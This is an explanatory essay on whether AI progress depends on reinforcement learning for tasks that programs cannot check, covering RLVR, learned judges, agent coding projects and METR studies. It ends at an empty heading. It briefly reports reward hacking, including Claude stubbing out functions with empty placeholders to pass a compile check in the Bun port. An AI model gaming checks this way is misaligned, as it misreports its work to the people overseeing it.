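# Does transformative AI need reinforcement learning on tasks that cannot be checked?

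## The argument and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Since 2024 AI companies have used it to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, far better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check many answers in moments. Plenty of valuable work has no such check. For example, no program can determine in advance which research problem will be worth a year of a laboratory's effort. Researchers disagree about how much this lack of automatic checks matters for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One argument is that it hardly matters, because programs can check most of the work that leads to transformative AI. Its opponents think that the speed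 of research depends on judgment and that nobody yet knows how to train judgment well.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers confused this with the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business, which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death or the two world wars.

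"Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" describe what a system can do. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that "transformative AI" refers to a system's effects, for instance on the economy or the power of states. That leaves the term vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what would count as change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

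The vagueness matters to the dispute. If only effects count, a system with mediocre judgment could qualify by changing the world enough. But Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, under which AI qualifies if it fits any one of a list of descriptions. One of these is AI that performs, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing certain new technologies. Using that description as the standard makes judgment a requirement, because deciding what to study is one of a scientist's functions.

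### How a language model learns from reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner describes this as a kind of imitation and contrasts it with the reinforcement learning that follows. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a problem and writes a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make similar chains more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong.

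The Chinese company DeepSeek published its procedure in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces sixteen attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The procedure then compares every attempt with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The number $A_i$, the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula contains no information about quality except the rewards, so if they are mistaken, training pushes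 just as hard in the wrong direction.

DeepSeek used simple rules to set rewards for mathematics and code. The model had to give its mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare them with the known solutions. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Trained with only these rewards and a minor rule about format, the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students.

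The name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR: a model tries a task many times and earns a reward when an automatic check passes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, together with the objective that training tries to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the model's response and $v$ is the score from the check. The second term measures how far the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had already used this formula, with a model of people's preferences in place of $v$. The new part was using a program instead of the preference model.

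Much of the appeal of automatic checks is their lower cost. Toner observes that if people have to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay to have graded, and hard tasks need expensive graders. With an automatic check, computing power becomes the main limit on the number of attempts.

### Learned judges

For everything else, companies use a learned judge, which is a model trained or prompted to score outputs that no program can check. DeepSeek needed one to reward helpfulness. It had an existing model compare pairs of responses to the same request, four times per pair with the responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a new model on about 66,000 of these pairs to give any response a single score. Asking a language model directly for a grade takes less work. Toner notes that this works for almost any kind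 of task, but nothing guarantees that the grade will reflect what the trainer cares about.

The danger is reward hacking, in which the model under training finds ways to raise its score without doing better work. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned judges on its reasoning tasks. In the final stage of training R1, it used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. By contrast, it trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. This is one company's recipe from January 2025, so the ratio is limited evidence, but it shows what people mean when they call learned judges weak.

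Programmed checks can also err, either by passing an incorrect solution, such as code that exploits a gap in the tests, or by rejecting a correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes the first error as the only one, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both and proposes corrections for each. The difference between a program and a learned judge is therefore one of degree.

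### The argument in four premises

A task is checkable if a program can score its result reliably and with little compute, with or without a known answer to compare it to. Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks the model did not train on.

1. Automating AI research, software and engineering is enough to bring transformative AI.
2. Most of that work is checkable.
3. Training on checkable tasks produces the skills that the work needs.
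4. Whatever remains is dispensable, or arrives by transfer or pretraining, or comes from humans, or can become checkable with some ingenuity.

If all four hold, weak learned judges barely delay transformative AI.

The premises come from different writers, not all of whom would accept the whole list. The best-known statement of the first is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He reasons that robotics and laboratory biology may stay hard for a long time, but AI research happens on computers. Once AI systems do that research, they build better AI systems, which can take on robotics and the rest of science.

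*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) is the nearest thing to a manifesto for the second premise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that the field advances mostly by scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Many of a researcher's tasks are things like cleaning data and launching experiments. This is a good argument that the work is routine, but it leaves open whether the work is checkable, since a routine change to a large training run may still need an expensive experiment to show that it helped. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, adds that more work is checkable if the parts of a task are counted separately.

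The third premise has a slogan, the "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei presents in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that some problems, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, including speed and low noise. As evidence, he points to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, most of which are easy to verify and have been solved. But he also observes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few of the tasks that might have shown AI succeeding without a check. Limiting the law to solvable tasks also protects it from refutation, because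 a defender can always say that a task AI fails at is unsolvable for now.

Optimists read the law as a promise about software and AI research, while the other camp can read it as a warning that AI will lag at everything that can't be checked. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. The law doesn't establish how much of AI research is verifiable, or how far skill at the verifiable part transfers to the rest.

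Premise 4 must cover whatever premises 2 and 3 do not, and it offers four ways to do so. Clark chooses the first, that AI systems without radical ideas could still push themselves forward, though more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers transfer. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that skills already generalise substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that cannot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, relies on human help as a fallback, arguing that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who spend their time setting directions while Claude does the rest can each steer far more work than before. Aschenbrenner chooses the remaining option, making judgment checkable, which the example below uses. The premise is hard to test because a defender faced with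 evidence against one option can switch to another.

Toner is somewhere between the camps. She guesses that automatic grading will spread to a few more fields, which make up a small share of what people want from AI, and that transfer will then be good enough for small hand-made sets of examples to cover much of the rest.

### Three senses of "need"

The claim that transformative AI "needs" hard-to-check tasks can mean three things. The skill claim is that transformative AI must be good at such tasks. The training claim is that it must become good at them through reinforcement learning on them. The delay claim is that transformative AI will arrive years later than it would if learned judges were as trustworthy as a good set of software tests.

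An anecdote from Situational Awareness shows how the first claim can be true and the second false. An intern at a leading AI laboratory kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher kept replying that they didn't need to be run because he could already predict the results. He had learned to do this through years of trying things out. If transformative AI needs this ability, the skill claim is true, because no program can score a hunch about an experiment that nobody has run.

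But a laboratory also has records of thousands of experiments that people did run. It can show a model the description of each one, hide the result, ask for a prediction, and let a program compare the prediction with what happened. The model trains only on a checkable task, and it may come out with better hunches about new experiments. In that case the training claim is false. (Predicting results is not quite the same as knowing which results are worth having, so the example shows a possibility and no more.)

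The delay claim is more independent of the other two than it looks. It could be true even if the training claim is false, because pretraining might eventually supply judgment, but so slowly that good learned judges would have saved years. It could also be false even if the training claim is true, if a little reinforcement learning with a mediocre judge is enough. The claim also depends on what counts as a delay. Aschenbrenner allows that the last tenth of an AI researcher's job may be especially hard to automate, and guesses that this "only delays things by a couple years", but a couple of years matters a great deal to someone planning for a date before 2030.

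### The opposing view

A research project requires a long series of decisions, most of them made before the evidence is in. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a laboratory that can write any program overnight still has to choose which few large experiments to run, and a bad choice wastes weeks of machine time. If AI takes over everything except these choices, progress will be limited by how quickly people can make them.

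The most detailed case for this comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research (SWE stands for software engineering). The post concedes that current models can complete software projects that would take a person months if they have a reliable test that is easy to run, because a failed test exposes each mistake and the model can try again. Without such a test, a bad decision goes uncorrected and later work builds on it. On this account, success at checkable tasks is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The post adds that little current AI research is fully checkable, since most of it requires either expensive experiments or taste in choosing and interpreting them.

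According to Redwood Research, taste is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. Taste seems to come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and it transfers poorly between fields. Pretraining is advancing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. A company also cannot simply apply RLVR to whole research projects, because DeepSeek's recipe takes sixteen attempts at every question. If a project occupies a computing cluster for a month, a single comparison would take sixteen cluster-months.

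Others share parts of this view. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, replying to Clark, expects models to take over the work of junior researchers but not to supply research taste, creativity or a long-term agenda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Patel doubts that checkable skills alone would automate even software engineering, since engineers also write memos about where a product should go. Amodei answered that such memos are the company's job, not the engineer's. But his own remaining doubt about the long run concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Anthropic likewise grants that more data and computing power may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it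 thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Clark admits that it is not yet clear how much research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. Redwood Research believes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, and that very fast AI engineers with middling taste would speed up progress a lot, as long as people kept supplying ideas.

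## What makes a task checkable, and how far software meets the test

The argument that weak learned judges barely matter assumes that most of the work leading to transformative AI is checkable. How plausible this is depends on how good a check has to be. Software is the natural field to examine because programmers wrote automatic tests for their code long before anyone trained language models on the results.

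### What a check has to provide

Wei lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, and does not merely sort them into right and wrong.

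These properties matter because a neural network learns through a huge number of small adjustments. Slow checks reduce the number of adjustments, and noisy ones make them less accurate. Of these properties, continuous reward is the easiest to do without, because even when a benchmark only marks each answer right or wrong, as most do, the average over many questions gives a graded score.

The puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve tackles problems like this with a clever form of guess-and-check, which works because a program can measure any candidate immediately. Few tasks are this easy to check. For example, anyone can quickly propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet makes them healthier would take years.

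A task is checkable if checking an answer takes little work, however much work the task itself takes. Wei starts from the gap between solving and checking, but training doesn't strictly need one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as calculating it, yet the task is perfectly checkable because a computer can do either almost instantly.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks instead whether an AI can "practice" a task, and sets three conditions in a passage that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's five properties all describe what makes a task rewardable. The other two conditions concern the attempt, and a task can fail them even if the check is flawless. For example, anyone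 can look up whether a company's shares rose in the year after a merger, but the company can't undo the merger and try many other versions of it.

A task can meet each of these conditions more or less fully, and preparation can help it meet them. Checking a competition answer in mathematics is hard work unless the checker has an answer key. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases can catch most of them in seconds. Preparation can also be reused. If an engineer spends a week writing a test suite and a model trains on it ten thousand times, that is very little work per attempt. For some tasks, preparation helps with only some of the answers. If the request is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle most answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

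Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which, Wei says, any layperson can quickly check. This overstates how much a layperson can check. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or whether the next engineer will be able to change the code without breaking it. A check can be fast, inexpensive and objective while measuring only part of what people want from the work. Low noise is the property that software tests most often lack.

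### Checks that the AI can run for itself

So far the trainer has done the checking. But an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task on a computer with little supervision, can also run checks while it works. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research divided tasks into three levels by who can readily check the work. At the easiest level, the AI can check its own work as it goes. At the middle level, only the trainer can readily check it, as when a model predicts the result of an old experiment and the trainer has the recorded result. At the hardest level, neither the AI nor the trainer can readily check the work.

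Greenblatt's impression is that performance falls much further when the AI can no longer check its own work than when the trainer can't check it either. If reinforcement learning explained most of the success on checkable tasks, the bigger drop should come at the hardest level, where reliable rewards run out. A trainer can still apply RLVR at the middle level, just as at the easiest. He attributes the pattern to agents writing their own tests at run time and fixing whatever fails for as long as the budget lasts.

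Greenblatt offers no measurements for this comparison, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Companies have good reason to train heavily on tasks with plentiful tests, and agents can often check their own work on those same tasks. He thinks both explanations contribute. If he is roughly right, some of the evidence for Wei's law, which is about training, is about what agents do after training. A company could then improve results by giving its agents better tests to run, without further training. This may also weaken the case for transfer, because persisting when a test fails is not obviously a skill that helps when there is no test.

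Agents can also do badly on a task that is easy to check, because it needs ideas. Greenblatt asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well and that was easy to score reliably. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days, or perhaps slightly more than a week. They spent most of the time on small adjustments and were poor at finding new approaches or choosing between them. Some software also needs ideas. Programs that run across many machines at once, or that depend on clever algorithms, are hard to build by fixing one failure after another.

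### Large projects with good tests

Greenblatt also had agents work on two very large software projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 person-years. Both could be checked easily and reliably. He estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or beat a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. He spent one or two hours writing instructions, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they declared the work finished. He has not disclosed what the projects were, so the estimates rest on his own judgment.

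Researchers often compare such results by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, maintains the best-known set of tasks for this. Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimates that, at a 50% success rate, the horizon is around 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. A model with a horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about a working month on the easily checked ones. The factor is rough, since he had expected 4 and finds well over 100 plausible.

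He also thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. Together, his estimates imply a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked projects than on the companies' ordinary work. Reliability is still a limit on easily checked projects. He expects the 50% horizon on them to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon stays at something more like hours or days.

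Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he asked sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They worked from scratch without internet access. Over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

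Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found that the check had to be "nearly perfect", or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he set up a system that tested every change before it could enter the code. The agents worked without supervision, but the environment they relied on took an expert a lot of time to design.

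Even with all its optimisations switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC, an established compiler, does with all optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but often failed because repairs kept breaking other parts. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded that AI is automating the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important.

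The second project changed a program that people already depended on. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside the browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig and had recurring memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it to Rust in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

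Sumner's reason for choosing Rust shows how a task can be made more checkable. In Zig, Bun's developers had to avoid many memory errors by following style rules that reviewers enforced by reading the code. In ordinary Rust code, many of the same errors stop the program from compiling. By changing the language, Sumner could replace part of a reviewer's judgment with an automatic check.

Bun's existing tests gave him another advantage. They contain about a million assertions, or individual statements about what the program should do, and they worked equally well on the new version because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript. Up to 64 copies of Claude first translated every file, then worked through some 16,000 compiler errors, and finally turned to the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to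 23. The whole port took 11 days. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the computing would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, and that Sumner thinks a human team would have needed about a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

The tests alone were not enough, though. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner dealt with this by using reviewing agents, which are learned judges used at run time. Two of them examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. He told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and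 the problem stopped within hours. The reviewers also caught errors that the compiler had missed, including one piece of code that released memory another part of the program was still using.

In both projects, people had settled most of what the software should do before the agents began. Sumner told Claude to copy the structure of the Zig code closely and left turning it into natural Rust for later. A C compiler has to do what existing C compilers do. Redwood Research's Greenblatt likewise finds agents especially good at replicating existing software. These results are impressive, but the software was about as checkable as software gets. Someone building a new product would not have a finished original to compare with or a million assertions already written.

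### Work that is easy to divide

One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that these successes show long time horizons. Suppose a company could hire unlimited people, but each could stay on the project for only a few days. This would be hopeless for many projects, but it might work quite well for copying an existing program that already has tests. Each newcomer could choose a failing test, look up the correct behaviour in the original, fix the copy and check that nothing else had broken.

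The commenter proposed defining the horizon by how long each of these people would have to stay. A project that takes one person a year might then have a horizon of only a few days or a week. On this view, agents do well partly because the work divides easily, and reinforcement learning explains less of their success. The commenter also expected such a crowd to write poor code and make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, which is roughly how agents fail.

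Greenblatt broadly agreed, but he had a smaller workforce in mind. His estimates allow the AI a budget of between 1% and 100% of what the human work would cost, which rules out an unlimited workforce. He added that a one-week horizon would be a bigger achievement under the new definition than under the old one, because many short efforts could add up to a large project. Reaching that horizon might speed up AI research a lot.

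An episode in Carlini's project supports the commenter. While the agents had hundreds of separate tests to satisfy, each could work on a different one. Then they started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively a single enormous test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini got them moving again by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, a complete C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, he could narrow down the fault by handing some of them back to GCC. Whether the kernel worked had been a reliable check from the start, but the agents needed a way to break it into pieces, and Carlini had one only because GCC already existed.

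A task's length alone is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that a typical one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is nearly impossible to divide among workers because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task is somewhat easier to divide, although its parts keep interfering with one another. For work that takes several people weeks, the idea of a time horizon may start to break down. Success on a year-long port doesn't show that agents can sustain a year-long investigation in which every decision depends on the last.

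### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

Even in software, code can pass its tests without doing the job well. METR examined this gap in August 2025 with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the developers had written and the agent hadn't seen.

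METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions, including four that had passed. None was ready to use. None of the four that had passed included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The sample was tiny and came from projects with high standards, and the model is now old. METR's staff also judged the code without asking the people who run the projects.

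A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems that open-source developers have solved, and an automatic grader runs tests on each new solution. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project will accept, from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

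The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so Wei's first property, that everyone agrees on good solutions, clearly fails here. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were not acceptable, and models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

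Nearly all of the tests' errors were passes for solutions that maintainers would reject. When maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This is a serious defect for training, because a model would earn the same reward for solutions that maintainers would reject as for ones they would accept.

Taste explains only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, where the code didn't solve the problem. More thorough tests could catch many of these errors, and so could tests for damage to other parts of the program. Such errors got through because the tests were inadequate, not because the task is hard to check. The remaining complaints were mainly about quality, such as code that was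 too long or ignored the project's conventions. These fit what Greenblatt calls taste, meaning good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. A program can enforce some simple conventions, but it usually takes a reader to judge whether code is clear and well organised.

METR's results suggest some improvement in quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many solutions moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet most of the improvement was in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The study can't show what caused the improvement. Over the whole period, scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison includes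 only the leading model of each period.

METR also doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might well have fixed many of the problems. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. The study still shows that a high score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can do the same share of a developer's work.

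The large projects had the same weakness. Redwood Research's Greenblatt described the code from his two projects as low in quality, though he has since developed methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable. Carlini called the compiler's code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. In 2025 METR thought it somewhat unlikely that code quality would become unimportant if AI systems maintained the code and nobody else had to read it, since good structure and documentation seem generally useful as projects grow. The compiler gives this view some support, because late in the project new features and repairs frequently broke what already worked, as happens in badly organised code. If poor organisation was the cause, its effects did eventually show up in the tests, but long after the decisions responsible for it, when the agents could no longer tell from the tests which decisions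 to change.

### When the attempts are too poor to grade

A task may look uncheckable because nobody has made a decent attempt at it. In August 2026 one researcher illustrated this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper that proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method. Each model had three attempts.

In the experiment, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players then compete over an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen six and picks a winner, and they choose their moves by searching ahead through possible continuations. A correct program therefore has to train the judge and run the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for such a program and counted how many each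 attempt met.

GPT-3's program soon strayed from the task. GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. Later models came close but made subtle mistakes. In one case, a missing minus sign made the liar help the other player when the two should have competed. Most attempts from GPT-5 onward largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

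Testing only whether the program was correct would have shown almost nothing but failure before GPT-5, then an apparent leap. But the number of requirements met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onwards, and the researcher concluded that progress had been measurable three years before it became useful. In 2023 the task would have seemed unsuitable for RLVR, because all the attempts were so far from correct that a check could barely have distinguished between them.

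The first of these conclusions is more convincing than the second. If the list of requirements separated GPT-3.5 from its successors, then a graded check could already have found something to grade in 2023. A test that only passed or failed the whole program could not. Part of the obstacle was thus the lack of what Wei calls continuous reward, which is a property of the check and which preparation can supply. (Training would also require differences among attempts by the same model, and three attempts are too few to say much about those.)

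One example can show that a task that looks uncheckable may later turn out to be checkable, but not how often this happens. The researcher also picked an assignment that current models are known to manage, which makes steady progress easier to find. The assignment was unusually easy to write a checklist for, because it is mostly code and the original paper had described the right design years earlier. It is much less clear what 14 requirements anyone could have written in 2018 to decide whether debate was worth studying.

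## How much of AI research can be checked

To estimate how much of AI research can be checked, it helps to break a project into steps, because some steps are easier to check than others. In a project on debate, for example, it is easy to check the code for the judge, but not the decision that debate is worth studying. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. This division is too coarse here, because programs can score some of the research, and some of the engineering is very expensive to check.

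### The steps of a research project

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a finer breakdown, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. The interviewees described their work as a loop: form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the results and start again. A bug or a surprising result can set off a smaller loop inside the larger one. Owen divided the loop into eight tasks and used the interviews to rate how easily AI could take over each one. A task can be easy to automate without being easy to check, so the last column of this table adds what checking each task would require.

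| Task | Example | Automation, according to Owen | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | Waiting to see whether the direction pays off |
| Detailed planning | Deciding which experiments come first | Unclear | Carrying out the plan and some alternatives |
| Prototype engineering | Trying a change to a model's architecture | Easier | Tests, if the design is precise |
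| Performance engineering | Making a program use less time or memory | Unclear | A clock and a comparison with the original program; at full scale, an expensive run |
| Debugging | Finding the cause of an error | Easier | Seeing whether the error has gone |
| Organising large training runs | Dividing computing power among jobs | Unclear | Records of how the jobs ran |
| Monitoring training runs | Noticing faults in the logs | Easier | Comparing alarms with faults that engineers confirmed |
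| Analysing results | Deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis | Harder | More experiments, or an expert's opinion |

Choosing what to study and interpreting the results, the first and last steps of the research loop, are the hardest tasks to check. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning is extremely important. One interviewee observed that a project that starts from an uninteresting topic stays uninteresting. But planning seemed to take little time of its own, while all the interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. The argument's second premise looks plausible if "most of the work" means most of the hours, but weaker if it means most of what determines whether a project succeeds.

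Another interviewee doubted that researchers could hand over only the coding. People who write the code for a new idea see every decision it involves, and they need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. On this view, automating the coding, which is the checkable middle of the research loop, makes the final stage harder. Eight interviews are too few to show how common such views are, and the interviewees had seen only the weak coding agents of 2024.

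### What a check costs

In 2026 Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted the work of AI companies by a stricter standard, which requires that a task be easy and cheap to check and that an agent can do it without new ideas. Writing a fast version of an experiment or a model architecture meets this standard if the specification is precise, because a program can compare the fast version at small scale with a slow one that is known to work. Building well-specified internal tools also meets it, as do some experiments, mainly those that use a good, cheap benchmark to test prompts or the software around a model.

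Much of the work on full-scale training runs is hard to check, even when people agree on what a good result is and a program can measure it. For example, engineers can speed up a run by letting its parts work without waiting for one another, but this may change what the model learns. The time saved is easy to measure. To find out whether the model got worse, however, the company has to train it, and it can't afford a run of that size for every proposed change. The check therefore lacks two other properties on Wei's list, speed and the capacity to test many solutions at once. Small runs are cheaper, but they can substitute for large ones only to the extent that they predict what happens in them.

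Greenblatt is unsure about collecting and processing data, and about building reinforcement learning environments, meaning the tasks, tools and scoring programs with which a model trains. It isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and he doesn't know how much harm it would do if a fairly large share of them were seriously flawed. This uncertainty complicates the argument that checkable tasks are enough, because someone has to write the checks, and whether a check is good may itself be hard to check. Even the respected tests in METR's study passed many changes that maintainers would have rejected.

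### Small tasks with rewards of their own

A company can also stop treating a research project as one task. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka makes this case in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He agrees that nobody really knows how to train a model to judge ideas, since the evidence about an idea is sparse and arrives long after someone has had it. But he lists narrower jobs that companies can train directly:

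- turning instructions into code, whether the instructions are detailed or vague;
- working out what a researcher wants, and getting better at this over time;
- running experiments and fixing minor faults along the way;
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic;
- finding anomalies in data;
- monitoring experiments and raising the alarm when something looks wrong.

These jobs take up a lot of a researcher's time, and Paleka thinks there are clear ways to generate many examples of each job, with labels or rewards. To train bug-finding, for instance, a company could plant errors in working code and reward the model for locating them. When there is no obvious reward, the company can record what its researchers type and train the model to imitate them, which requires no check.

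The case is stronger for some items than for others. Planted bugs have known answers, as do old training runs that crashed for known reasons, though planted bugs may be easier to find than accidental ones. But only the researcher can judge whether an AI has worked out what they want, and they may not know until they see the result. Paleka offers no experiment, but his argument affects how to interpret trials of AI agents as researchers. An agent that fails at a whole project may still be able to do most of the jobs within it, so a failed project is weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up research.

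### Agents with a score to improve

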